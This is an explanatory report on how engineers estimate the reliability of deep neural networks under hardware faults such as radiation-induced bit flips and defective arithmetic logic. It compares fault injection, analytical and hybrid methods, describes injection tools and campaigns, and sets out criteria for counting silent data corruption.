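# Fault injection, analytical and hybrid methods for estimating the reliability of deep neural networks

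## Hardware faults in neural networks and how their effects are measured

Reliability estimation for deep neural networks predicts how often hardware faults will make a network give a wrong answer. A deep neural network is a program that learns a task from examples, such as telling pedestrians from cyclists in camera images. Faults can occur in the chips it runs on, as when a stray particle flips a stored bit or a worn-out transistor leaves a signal stuck at one value. Many such faults have no effect that a user could notice, but a few change the answer while the system keeps running normally. Engineers who put networks into cars, satellites or data centres want to know what fraction of these faults do so.

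Researchers estimate how hardware faults affect a neural network by corrupting values on purpose and observing the output, by calculating the effect from the structure of the network and the chip, or by combining the two. Waiting for faults to occur naturally works poorly because a single chip can run for years without a harmful fault, and a silent fault leaves no record. All three methods require first knowing how the chip runs the network.

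### How a trained network runs on a chip

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Ahmadilivani (2025), in *Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, gives the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

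y = φ(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ + b)

where the x are the inputs, the w the weights, b the bias and φ the non-linear function. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training fixes the weights. Running the trained network on a new input, which engineers call inference, leaves the weights as they are but produces a fresh set of neuron outputs, or activations, every time. In a classifier the last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision.

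Almost all of this arithmetic consists of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. Accelerators, which are chips specialised for neural networks, perform many of these operations in parallel. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout. Large off-chip memory (DRAM) feeds a buffer on the chip, and the buffer feeds a grid of processing elements. Each element has a multiplier, an adder and its own small memories. Latches, which are tiny storage cells, hold values between steps.

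Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a systolic array, the kind of processing grid that Google uses in its own accelerators. A fault can occur at any stage of its computation. The 8-bit weights stay in place while 8-bit activations move through the grid from left to right. The products add up in 32-bit registers down each column, and a 32-bit accumulator at the bottom finishes the sum. A rounding stage then shifts the sum right, which drops its lowest bits, and clips the result to the 8-bit range. This value goes through the non-linear function and, in some layers, pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

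### Transient and permanent faults

A fault is a physical disturbance or defect in the hardware. Transient faults appear briefly and go away, and their best-known cause is radiation. If a particle deposits more than a certain amount of charge in a transistor, called the critical charge, the stored bit flips. This is called a soft error because it corrupts the data without damaging the chip. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) lists three sources of soft errors at ground level: high-energy neutrons from cosmic rays, low-energy neutrons that react with boron in the chip, and alpha particles from radioactive traces in the chip's own materials. Ahmadilivani gives a flux of about 14 neutrons per square centimetre per hour on the ground and 228 times as many at 10 kilometres.

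A transient fault has a brief cause, but the wrong value it produces can last much longer. A flipped bit in a stored weight corrupts the calculation for every input until the weight is rewritten, whereas a flipped bit in an activation affects only the input being processed. In arithmetic logic, which stores nothing, a brief disturbance counts as a fault only if a latch or memory cell captures it.

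Permanent faults are lasting defects caused by manufacturing or wear. They are usually modelled as a bit or signal stuck at 0 or 1. Such a defect has no effect when the correct value matches the stuck one, so even a permanent fault may cause errors only occasionally. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from ByteDance's training clusters. They replayed the work that had exposed each defect, and the share of replays with errors ranged from 100% on some devices to one in a hundred million on others.

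Those defects were in the logic that does the arithmetic, which the standard protection for memory does not cover. An error-correcting code stores a few extra check bits with each piece of data and can repair a flipped bit when the chip reads the data back, but it cannot detect that a multiplier produced the wrong product. Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between the memory's error counts and the wrong results. Meta (2025) estimates that silent corruption now affects about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for soft-error bit flips. Meta gives no time period for either figure, so they compare how common the two problems are but are not failure rates.

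Imitating faults requires a fault model, which is an assumption about what a fault does. The most common model is one random bit flip per run. This model has decent support for memory. *UniCASE* (2026), which proposes a protected number format, cites earlier studies in which single flips dominate, but adds that flips in neighbouring cells become more likely as transistors shrink. Defects in logic behave differently. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated stuck-at faults in a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates. Half of the corrupted values became zero. Among the ordinary bit-flip corruptions, fewer than 40% involved a single bit.

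### What one flipped bit does to a number

How much damage a flip does depends on which bit it hits and on the number stored there. The 32-bit floating-point format, long the default for neural networks, splits its bits into one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number E from 0 to 255, and 23 fraction bits f. For ordinary numbers the value is

(−1)^s × 1.f × 2^(E − 127)

The format reserves E = 0 for zero and extremely small numbers, and E = 255 for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the result of undefined operations.

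The weight 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, and its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the field's top bit adds 128, which raises the field to 254 and the weight to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest exponent bit instead raises the field to 127 and the weight to 1.0. The weight 3.0 is 1.5 × 2¹, and its exponent field holds 128, or 10000000. Flipping the top bit sets the field to zero and shrinks the weight to about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹, which is effectively zero.

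| Stored value | Flipped bit | Exponent field | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | top exponent bit | 126 → 254 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 0.5 | lowest exponent bit | 126 → 127 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | sign bit | unchanged | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | top fraction bit | unchanged | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | lowest fraction bit | unchanged | about 0.50000006 |
| 3.0 | top exponent bit | 128 → 0 | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| 1.0 | top exponent bit | 127 → 255 | infinity |
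| 1.5 | top exponent bit | 127 → 255 | NaN |

Every floating-point number with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024) points out that most parameters fall in that range. Flipping that bit therefore nearly always makes the number far larger. Li and colleagues flipped single bits in a simulated accelerator running image classifiers. Flips in the high exponent bits were the likely cause of wrong decisions, more so when they went from 0 to 1, while flips in the sign and fraction bits seldom did harm. The effect also depends on the stored value. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) flipped the same bit in many activations of one layer of a small image classifier, and accuracy barely changed for some ranges of the original value but dropped sharply for others.

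A single bit flip can cause a much larger error in a floating-point weight than in an integer one. Many accelerators store weights as 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, with a separate scale factor to convert them back. The top bit has a place value of −128 and the others have 64, 32 and so on down to 1, so a single flip changes the integer by at most 128. With a scale factor of 1/128, the largest possible error is 1.0. At that scale, the weight 0.5 is stored as 64. Flipping its top bit gives −64, or −0.5, and flipping its lowest bit gives 65, or about 0.508.

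Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, put this into a formula. If each bit of a B-bit integer flips independently with probability p, the variance of the error in the weight is

p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3

The fraction is the sum of the squared place values, 1 + 4 + 16 and so on. For 8 bits the sum is 21,845, so one random flip typically shifts the value by about 52 steps (root-mean-square). In floating point, an exponent flip multiplies the number instead of adding to it, and rare large errors dominate the average. The formula assumes independent flips, so it suits scattered memory upsets but is of little use for the clustered errors that Tung and colleagues found.

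Formats without an exponent can also be vulnerable to bit flips. Li and colleagues tested fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied binary point. A 32-bit version with 21 bits before the point had a rate of wrong decisions 260 times that of a version with 5. (Their summary calls these fields exponent and mantissa, but the bit counts belong to their two fixed-point formats.) A network whose values are small doesn't need the extra range, which allows a flipped bit to cause a larger error.

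### From a wrong value to a wrong decision

Engineers distinguish faults, errors and failures. A fault is a physical event. An error is its observable consequence inside the system, such as a wrong number in a register. A failure is an error that reaches the user as incorrect service. A fault that leaves the output unchanged is called a masked fault, and masking can happen at any stage between the affected bit and the network's decision.

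Suppose a fault changes a weight from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the chip reloads the weight before using it, or an error-correcting code repairs it, the fault has no effect. The product is also still correct if the incoming activation is zero, which is common because ReLU outputs many zeros. If the activation is 0.8, the product is about 1.4 × 10³⁸ and dominates the sum. ReLU passes positive values unchanged, so the error spreads through the next layer and the final scores are probably meaningless.

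If the weight had been −0.5, the same flip would have produced an equally huge negative sum. ReLU would then have returned zero, removing one neuron's contribution for that input, which the network may well tolerate. The flip from 0.5 to 1.0 is even milder because it adds 0.4 to the sum, which later layers can often absorb.

Much of the masking in an integer accelerator happens in the rounding stage. If the 32-bit accumulator holds 5,000 and the rounding stage divides by 128, the rounded result is 39. A flip in the fourth-lowest bit changes 5,000 to 4,992, and the result is still 39. A flip in the 21st-lowest bit adds more than a million, but the rounding stage clips the result to 127, so the error remains but is limited by the 8-bit range.

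Jonckers and colleagues measured how often such errors reach the output by simulating the accelerator at register-transfer level, which describes a chip as registers and the logic between them, clock cycle by clock cycle. In each run they flipped one random bit of one register at a random cycle and compared the output with that of a fault-free run, which most papers call the golden run. Faults in the grid's 8-bit registers had little effect. The 32-bit accumulator was the most vulnerable because it has high-order bits and holds live data for a long time. In a small three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, about 25% of accumulator faults changed the predicted digit. In LeNet, a more redundant network on the same task, the highest rate was about 2.5%.

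LeNet's figure rose to 30% on a harder set of colour photographs. Jonckers and colleagues suggest that this version of the network had less margin for error because it was less accurate to begin with, at 70.8% against 98.6%. That is plausible, but the images changed along with the accuracy, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Comparing a faulty run with an otherwise identical fault-free run shows the fault's effect. If the outputs match, the chip or the network masked the fault. A wrong output without a crash or warning is a silent data corruption (SDC). A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) is a crash, a hang or a reported error that the system cannot repair. In one ByteDance training job, a corrupted remainder calculation produced an out-of-bounds table index, and the program crashed. Zheng and colleagues count crashes separately from DUEs, and Tung and colleagues count hangs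 separately, but here DUE covers both.

A neural network outputs a list of scores, but users usually care only about which score is highest. An SDC is therefore called critical if it changes the decision, such as the predicted class, and tolerable if it changes only the scores. Tolerable SDCs can be much more common than critical ones. In the smallest array they tried, Jonckers and colleagues found that almost 18% of faults in LeNet's pooling registers changed the scores, but almost none changed the predicted digit.

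### How often faults occur and how often they matter

Each of those percentages is a vulnerability factor, the probability that a fault in a given place leads to a failure once the fault has occurred. They do not measure how often failures happen in the field. Li and colleagues collected such probabilities from several studies of networks for image recognition and driving. Most were between about 0.1% and 1.6%, so the great majority of faults had no effect on the result. The figures cannot be used as a ranking because the studies differed in fault model and number format.

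The raw fault rate is how often faults occur before any masking. Engineers express both fault rates and failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one event per billion hours of operation. One device would take about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours, but a fleet of 100,000 devices would take 14 months. In an example from Ahmadilivani, 50 systems run for 1,000 hours each and two fail, which is two failures in 50,000 hours, or 40,000 FIT.

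The raw fault rate of a memory can be calculated from the rate per bit. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues quote a probability of 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ that ground-level neutrons flip a given bit of on-chip memory (SRAM) in one nanosecond, which is 4.8 × 10⁻¹² per hour, or 0.0048 FIT per bit. Ten million 32-bit weights take up 320 million bits, so a chip that kept them all in unprotected SRAM would have one flip about every 27 days on average. If one flip in a hundred caused a failure, failures would occur about seven years apart.

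Raw rates should be treated with some caution. The same paper repeats an estimate that a network with more than 10 million parameters has a 10% chance of at least one bit flip per month. The per-bit figure implies a chance of about 67% at 32 bits per parameter and 24% at 8 bits, so the two figures must be based on different assumptions.

The two quantities also change independently. Flying the same chip and network at 10 kilometres increases the neutron flux 228-fold but leaves the vulnerability factor unchanged. Storing the network's numbers in a different format can change the vulnerability factor several-fold without changing how likely each memory cell is to flip. In Li and colleagues' simulations of one image classifier, moving from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point cut the probability of a wrong decision from 1.62% to 0.28%.

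An "SDC rate" in an injection study is usually the fraction of injected faults that cause silent data corruption, which makes it a vulnerability factor. The bit error rate is the fraction of bits that an experimenter corrupts at once. Neither is a rate over time, and the bit error rate is an experimental setting that need not match conditions on a real chip.

Methods for estimating these quantities fall into three families:

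- **Fault injection** corrupts a running or simulated system on purpose and records the effect on its output. About 90% of the studies in Ahmadilivani's literature review rely on it.
- **Analytical methods** estimate vulnerability by calculation from the structure of the network or the chip, without injecting the faults one by one.
- **Hybrid methods** build the estimate from both, for instance by using analysis to rule out harmless faults and injecting only the rest.

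## Why most studies use fault injection

The 90% figure comes from *A Systematic Literature Review on Hardware Reliability Assessment Methods* (2023). Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues searched Google Scholar and the databases of the main engineering publishers for phrases such as "soft errors in DNNs", then followed up the references and citations of the papers they found. They picked 242 papers by title and abstract, and kept 139 after reading further. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, focus on neural networks and describe its assessment method clearly. Of the 139 papers, 125 used fault injection, 11 used analytical methods and three used hybrid ones.

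The count may favour injection studies, because one search phrase was "fault injection in DNNs" and none named an analytical or hybrid method. The review also gives February 2022 as the date of the search, although it covers papers up to the end of 2022. February 2023 would fit better, since the preprint appeared in May 2023.

Fault injection covers several kinds of experiment. In simulation, researchers corrupt values inside a software model of the network or the chip. In emulation, they run the network on a real processor while a tool flips bits in it. In irradiation, they put the chip in a particle beam. The table counts the studies that the review cites under each heading.

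| Approach | What researchers corrupt | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The network in ordinary software, with no model of the chip | 39 |
| Simulation | The network in software, with a simplified model of the accelerator | 18 |
| Simulation | A register-transfer-level model of the chip | 8 |
| Emulation | A GPU | 23 |
| Emulation | An FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuits) | 19 |
| Emulation | An ordinary processor (CPU) | 10 |
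| Irradiation | A chip in a particle beam | 19 |

The rows add up to 136 because 11 studies used both emulation and a beam. The largest group, almost a third of the injection studies, did not model a chip.

### Later counts

*Resilience of deep learning applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and Miele, 2024) covers research from January 2019 to March 2024. The survey selected 85 papers from 2,163 search results, and 76 of them present new technical work. Of these, 44 mainly analyse how vulnerable networks are, and 32 mainly propose protections. All 44 analysis papers inject faults: 27 by simulation alone, nine by emulation alone, two by irradiation alone and six by a mixture. The only paper labelled "analytical" is one of the 32 on protection.

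This share is higher than the earlier review's 90%, but much of the difference comes from how the two reviews classify methods. Bolchini and colleagues count three methods as simulation that the earlier review classes as analytical or hybrid. One is SERN, a formula for the rate of wrong decisions, which its developers checked by injection. The others are FIdelity, which combines injection with an analysis of the accelerator, and a method that injects faults into a few parameters and trains a model to predict the vulnerability of the rest. A follow-up to FIdelity and two further studies that replace some injections with trained models could also count as hybrid. Moving all six would leave 38 of the 44 papers, or 86%, as pure injection, which roughly agrees with the earlier review.

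Later surveys do not give a comparable share. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) covers 160 papers and repositories, but it leaves out analytical estimates because its subject is failures across whole AI systems and the tools that imitate them. *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) counts papers in the IEEE's library that match the phrase "Reliability of neural network". The number rose noticeably from 2018, but the survey does not sort the papers by method.

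### Reasons for the popularity of injection

Habit is part of the explanation. Engineers had long injected faults into other computer systems, and Ahmadilivani and colleagues suggest that early researchers on neural network reliability used the conventional method. This probably explains the first few years after 2017, when the subject took off, but it is a less convincing explanation of why researchers were still building new injectors in 2026.

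Convenience explains more of the preference for fault injection. A researcher can inject faults into a network in ordinary software on an ordinary computer, often with free tools. Bolchini and colleagues list 14 open-source packages from the papers they reviewed, although only 12 of the 44 analysis papers came with released software. Injection is also simple enough to do without these tools, and researchers who develop protections often write their own injectors.

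Injecting faults in software is much faster than simulating the hardware. When Ruospo and colleagues injected faults into a small digit classifier in software, each image took about 47 milliseconds on a server. *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches* (Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues, 2021) reports that simulating the hardware for a seven-layer network can take about 25 minutes per image. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough. At 25 minutes each, a thousand runs would take more than two weeks on one machine.

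*On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems* (Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers rely on software-level studies mainly because they are the easiest to carry out, even though they may not be reliable. It compared software and hardware injection on 14 networks and found that the two gave very different results. Ruospo and colleagues, also at the Politecnico di Torino, value software injection because it can characterise a network before a chip is chosen, but they too concede that its fault models are not very accurate. For example, flipping a bit in a stored weight only matters if the chip's memory lacks error correction.

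Fault injection is also flexible. An injector can in principle imitate any fault on any platform, though researchers use only a small part of this range. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of language models, covers only random bit flips during computation, because it assumes that error-correcting codes deal with memory faults and that permanent errors are relatively easy to detect. The second assumption is doubtful for ByteDance's defective GPUs, some of which produced errors only very rarely.

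Researchers keep to simple fault models partly because it is hard to know which multi-bit faults to inject. An injector can apply any of the more than four billion possible patterns of flipped bits in a 32-bit number, only 32 of which are single-bit flips. Ruospo and colleagues point out that there is no statistical rule for choosing which patterns to try, so a selection may make the network look much safer or much more fragile than it is. Researchers must find out which patterns a real design produces before they can reproduce them by injection, and Tung and colleagues used more than three million simulator hours to do this in a gate-level study of a GPU.

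Access to a design also limits the choice of platform. Buccellato and colleagues could not directly simulate the registers of an AMD accelerator because AMD supplies it in obfuscated form, without its circuit description. Instead, they flipped bits in the memory that configures the FPGA. The review by Ahmadilivani and colleagues found very few studies of the control logic, the part of an accelerator that directs the calculation. Ruospo and colleagues reported in 2021 that delays and short circuits between neighbouring wires had also received little attention.

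A stronger reason is that injection measures failures directly, as wrong decisions, crashes or lost accuracy. Most analytical methods produce scores that rank neurons or layers by importance, and Ahmadilivani and colleagues concluded in 2023 that none of those they found could estimate a network's reliability on its own. An engineer needs a probability or a rate, rather than a ranking, to show that a system meets a safety target.

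Still, a direct measurement depends on the conditions of the experiment. In *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026) tested vision transformers, a type of image network, with both neutron beams and software injection. In both kinds of test, choosing input images by the network's confidence in its answers changed the failure rate by up to a factor of ten. The small random samples of images that are usually used could substantially underestimate the failure rate. Bolchini and colleagues add that results are hard to compare because teams report different measures.

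Finally, researchers use injection to check the other methods. All the analytical studies in the 2023 review compared their estimates with injection results. Even a team that proposes to replace injection will usually run an injection campaign. This practice may be why Bolchini and colleagues labelled SERN as simulation.

Comparing an analytical method with fault injection tests the method's accuracy only for the faults that were injected. Suppose the method predicts how often single-bit flips in the weights change a network's decision, and injecting the same flips in software gives the same answer. The agreement shows that the calculation is right for that fault model. If the real chip mostly suffers multi-bit errors in its arithmetic units, both estimates will be wrong in the same way. Irradiation is a more independent check because the researcher does not choose which bits the beam changes.

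### How the three families compare

Ahmadilivani and colleagues rated the three families of methods in their review. The table gives their ratings in slightly shortened form.

| | Fault injection | Analytical | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | High | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Development time | Low to moderate | Moderate | High |
| Accuracy | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Moderate |
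| Takes account of the accelerator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Range of fault models | All | Few | Few |
| Visibility of how faults spread | High in simulation, moderate in emulation, low under irradiation | High | High |
| Level of implementation | Software and hardware | Software | Software |
| Helps design protections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Typical results | Accuracy loss, fault classes, vulnerability factors, SDC rate | Criticality scores, sensitivity, estimated vulnerability | FIT rate, estimated vulnerability |

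The first two rows show the main trade-off. An injection study is quick to set up but slow to run, because each fault needs at least one more run of the network and most faults are masked. An analytical method takes longer to develop, but it can then estimate the vulnerability of many neurons or weights at once.

These judgements are qualitative, and the evidence behind them is uneven. The hybrid column is based on three papers. The injection column covers experiments ranging from a few lines of Python to neutron beam tests, so some of its entries overrate the most common kind of study. For instance, the column lists injection as taking account of the accelerator, but the 39 studies in ordinary software do not. The same review calls high-level software simulation inaccurate, so "moderate to high" can only describe the more realistic experiments.

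The rating for analytical methods is also hard to reconcile with the review's closing discussion, which argues that existing analytical and hybrid methods can assess reliability as realistically as injection. The table is probably more accurate. The review notes elsewhere that the analytical methods ignore the accelerator, and their agreement with injection varied. Simple estimates from quantities such as the largest neuron value were the fastest but least accurate, while methods that trace each neuron's contribution to the output came closer to injection results.

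### The forecast and the papers of 2025 and 2026

Ahmadilivani and colleagues expected analytical and hybrid methods to catch up with fault injection in number of papers. They argued mainly that as networks grew, methods that avoid rerunning the network for every injection should become more attractive.

One weakness of this argument is that a larger network makes each injection run slower but doesn't by itself require more runs. Ruospo and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that, for a fixed margin of error, the required sample is practically the same for 50 million possible faults as for 100 million. Engineers who want separate figures for every layer need a sample for each, so they benefit less from this.

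Recent studies of language models still use fault injection despite the models' size. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injects intermittent faults into models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters during training on a single GPU. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injects faults at the level of individual GPU instructions. The 2023 review had found almost no work outside image recognition and none on faulty parameters or computing units during training. Researchers have since begun to fill both gaps using injection. The training experiments used models far smaller than the largest in commercial use, so they do not show whether injection remains practical at that scale.

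Researchers have also made fault injection more realistic. Of the 44 analysis papers in Bolchini and colleagues' review, 13 work across several layers of the system. A typical one injects faults into a detailed hardware model for one operation, records the resulting errors, and then applies them to the whole network in software. *ENFOR-SA* (2026), an injector for systolic arrays, continues this approach. Ruospo and colleagues called for "hybrid" solutions in 2021, by which they meant combinations of injection techniques. Part of the demand that analysis was forecast to meet may have gone to these combinations instead.

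Analysis has made some progress in reducing the computation that fault injection requires. Bires and colleagues need fewer injections because they use the finding that a flip's effect depends on the stored value. In a 2026 paper, Ahmadilivani and colleagues calculate how a flipped register bit changes a layer's output, which replaces a slow cycle-by-cycle simulation of the accelerator. They still injected more than 1,000 faults per convolutional layer, the type of layer that scans an image for local patterns.

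The same paper compares four ways of assessing the circuits that multiply and add numbers in an accelerator: detailed logic simulation, emulation, a simpler simulation of the circuit's structure, and a Petri net, which is a mathematical model that represents data and faults as tokens moving through a diagram of the circuit. The team recommends the structural simulation and the Petri net for estimates early in a design, when engineers are still comparing options. For highly accurate results, it recommends logic simulation and emulation, both of which inject faults. Some of the people who made the forecast also made these recommendations, which suggests that analysis has found a use in early design but has not replaced injection where accuracy matters most.

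## Running an injection campaign and deciding what counts as a failure

In an injection campaign, the researcher runs a network thousands or even millions of times, corrupting it in each run, with the correct output known in advance. The result is the share of runs that fail, which depends heavily on which faults the researcher injects and which outcomes count as failures.

### The steps of a campaign

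Most campaigns follow the same steps:

1. Choose a fault model, such as one random bit flip per run, and the parts of the network it may hit.
2. Run the network without faults on the test inputs and save the outputs.
3. Pick a site (a layer and a position within it) and a bit of the number stored there.
4. Corrupt the value.
5. Run the network on an input.
6. Compare the output with the saved fault-free output for the same input.
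7. Classify the result as masked, a tolerable SDC, a critical SDC or a DUE.
8. Restore the original value.
9. Repeat with a new fault until the sample is large enough.

A random flip should be equally likely to land on any weight bit, because real memory upsets hit every bit with roughly equal probability. VGG16, a widely used image classifier, has about 15 million weights in its 13 convolutional layers and about 120 million in its three fully connected layers, which link every neuron to every output of the layer before. If a tool gave each layer the same chance, 81% of the flips would land in the convolutional layers, which hold 11% of the weights. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) describes PyTorchALFI, a tool from Intel that can choose layers in proportion to their size.

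PyTorchALFI also draws all the faults before the campaign starts. The number of faults is the number of images times the number of passes through them times the number of faults per image, so 1,000 images, five passes and one fault per image take 5,000 faults. The tool saves the faults in a file so that a researcher can apply the same ones to the original network and to a protected version. Any difference in the results then comes from the protection rather than from differences in the faults drawn.

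If a single-flip campaign doesn't restore the original value after each run, the thousandth run will contain a thousand flips. *SpikeFI* (2024), an injector for networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, has a function that restores the original weight as soon as the faulty layer finishes its calculation.

### Corrupting weights and activations

A tool can corrupt the weights before a run begins, since training has already fixed them. Activations do not exist until the network processes an input, so the tool has to corrupt them during the run.

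*Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) is a fault injector from Harvard built on Keras, a Python library for neural networks. It injects faults into weights by editing the saved values before the run, which adds no running time. But to inject faults into activations, it adds corrupting operations to the calculation itself, which slows the network by a factor of up to 3.5.

*PyTorchFI* (Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) injects errors using PyTorch hooks, which are functions that run whenever a layer finishes and can change its output. Adding a layer after every convolution would have meant rewriting each network, and changing PyTorch's own code would have required separate versions for different processors. Injecting an error with a hook added less than 10 milliseconds to a run.

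TensorFlow did not allow changes to a network's calculation once a program had set it up. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) therefore copied the calculation and gave the copy operators that can corrupt their own outputs. These operators are written in Python, and injection runs took roughly 20 to 130 times as long as runs with injection switched off, which use the original operators. Even so, 10,000 injections took three to four hours on average.

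| Tool | Framework | Weights | Activations | Number of faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ares | Keras | Edited before the run | Corrupted during the run | A set bit error rate |
| TensorFI | TensorFlow | Assumed correct | Operator outputs corrupted in a copy of the network | One per run, one per type of operation, or a set probability for each operator |
| PyTorchFI | PyTorch | Edited before the run | Hooks | A chosen number |
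| PyTorchALFI | PyTorch | Edited before the run | Hooks | A chosen number or a fraction of all values |
| MRFI | PyTorch | Hooks | Hooks | A chosen number or a set bit error rate |

*MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the most modular of these tools. A selector picks where to inject faults, and an error model determines what happens to the values there. Optional observers compare each layer with its fault-free state. The settings are in a separate file, so researchers can change the experiment without editing the network's code.

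A weight fault, unlike an activation fault, carries over from one input to the next, so researchers have to decide how long it should last. PyTorchALFI can change the fault after every image, every batch or every full pass through the test set. Changing it after every image suits a buffer that the chip reloads often, while keeping it for the whole test set suits a memory that holds the same weights for days.

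The choice also affects how much evidence a campaign provides. Testing 100 weight faults on 1,000 images each gives 100,000 comparisons but covers only 100 bits, and images that share a faulty weight tend to fail together. An overall failure rate of 1% could mean that one fault causes failures on every image or that each of the 100 faults causes failures on ten. In the first case, an engineer could fix the problem by protecting the affected weight.

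A convolutional layer also reuses each weight at many positions in an image, so a flipped weight usually does more damage than a flipped activation. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit in the first layer of VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16, and averaged the results over 10,000 images. Accuracy stayed at 76.49% after activation flips and fell to 76.34% after weight flips.

### One flip per run or many at once

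A single-flip campaign measures the vulnerability factor, the probability that one fault causes a failure. Mahmoud and colleagues ran more than 107 million injections on six image classifiers with 8-bit activations, flipping one bit of one random activation each time. Slightly under 1% of the flips changed the predicted class.

Campaigns that set a bit error rate measure how much corruption a network can tolerate. This matters to engineers who want to save power by lowering memory voltage, which makes many cells unreliable at once. Reagen and colleagues flipped random weight bits at rates between roughly one in a billion and one in ten. Classification error stayed flat at low rates and rose steeply beyond a threshold. To check the method, the team lowered the memory voltage on a real accelerator, counted the flipped bits, and ran the same small digit classifier at the same rates in Ares,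 their fault injection framework. The simulated classification errors differed from the measured ones by 12% on average.

Bit error rates can be misleading when comparing networks of different sizes. Reagen and colleagues found that, with 16-bit weights, VGG16 kept its full accuracy up to a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ and a small digit classifier up to 6 × 10⁻⁶. These limits amount to about nine flips in VGG16's roughly 2.2 billion bits of weights and about 58 flips in the small network's 9.6 million. The small network's limit is therefore 1,500 times higher as a rate but less than seven times higher as a number of flips. The rate is still the right figure for choosing a memory voltage, because a larger network collects more flips from the same kind of memory.

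The average can also hide a wide spread. At a rate of one bit in a thousand, the small digit classifier had a mean error of 12.2% over 100 random fault patterns but a median of only 6.8%, because a few patterns caused most of the error.

A failure rate measured with many flips per run depends on the number of flips, so it is not a vulnerability factor. If each flip independently had a 1% chance of changing the decision, a run with 100 flips would go wrong about 63% of the time. Chen and colleagues found a large difference even between two fairly mild settings. With one flip per run, fewer than 1% of faults made a recurrent network (which carries information from one step of a sequence to the next) misread a digit. With one flip for each type of operation in the network, the figure was about 38%.

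TensorFI also has an "errorRate" mode, which sets the probability of corrupting each operator's output, not the fraction of bits that flip. A value of 25% is reasonable there, whereas a bit error rate of 25% would make any network's predictions useless.

At very low bit error rates, the expected number of flips, which is the number of bits multiplied by the rate, can be below one. A tool that rounds an expected 0.4 flips to zero never injects a fault. MRFI instead draws the number of flips from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, independent events occur. With an average of 0.4, about a third of the runs contain at least one flip.

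*Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024), for example, uses both designs. It injects single flips into the weights and then multiple flips at a set bit error rate. For activations, it specifies which part of a layer's output to corrupt as well as which bits, so that the errors form clusters.

### Failure criteria for classifiers

Under the strictest criterion, any difference from the fault-free output is a failure. This works for a payroll program but is much too sensitive for a neural network. In the VGG-11 experiment, a single bit flip in the first layer altered nearly every neuron in the fully connected layers, yet accuracy barely changed.

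In their 2017 accelerator study, Li and colleagues defined four looser criteria, which other researchers still use:

- **SDC-1:** the top class differs from the top class in the fault-free run.
- **SDC-5:** the top class is not among the top five classes of the fault-free run.
- **SDC-10%:** the confidence score of the top class changes by more than 10%.
- **SDC-20%:** the same score changes by more than 20%.

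Suppose a network without faults labels an image "truck" with a confidence of 0.60 and ranks "car" second. The table shows how four possible faulty results would count, with changes in confidence measured relative to the original 0.60.

| Faulty result | Any change | SDC-1 | SDC-5 | SDC-10% | SDC-20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, 0.59 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Truck, 0.50 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
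| Car 0.35, truck 0.30 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bird 0.99 (previously ranked 200th) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Li and colleagues found little difference between the four criteria for networks with 1,000 classes, because a fault that changed the top class usually replaced it with one from far down the original ranking and changed the top score a lot. For a network with ten classes, SDC-5 was rare because the top five includes half the classes, while the two confidence criteria gave high rates. One of their networks produced a ranking without confidence scores, so only SDC-1 and SDC-5 applied to it.

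The usual split between critical and tolerable SDCs corresponds to SDC-1, because a critical SDC is one that changes the decision. The confidence criteria matter when another program uses the score, for example to ignore detections below 0.5.

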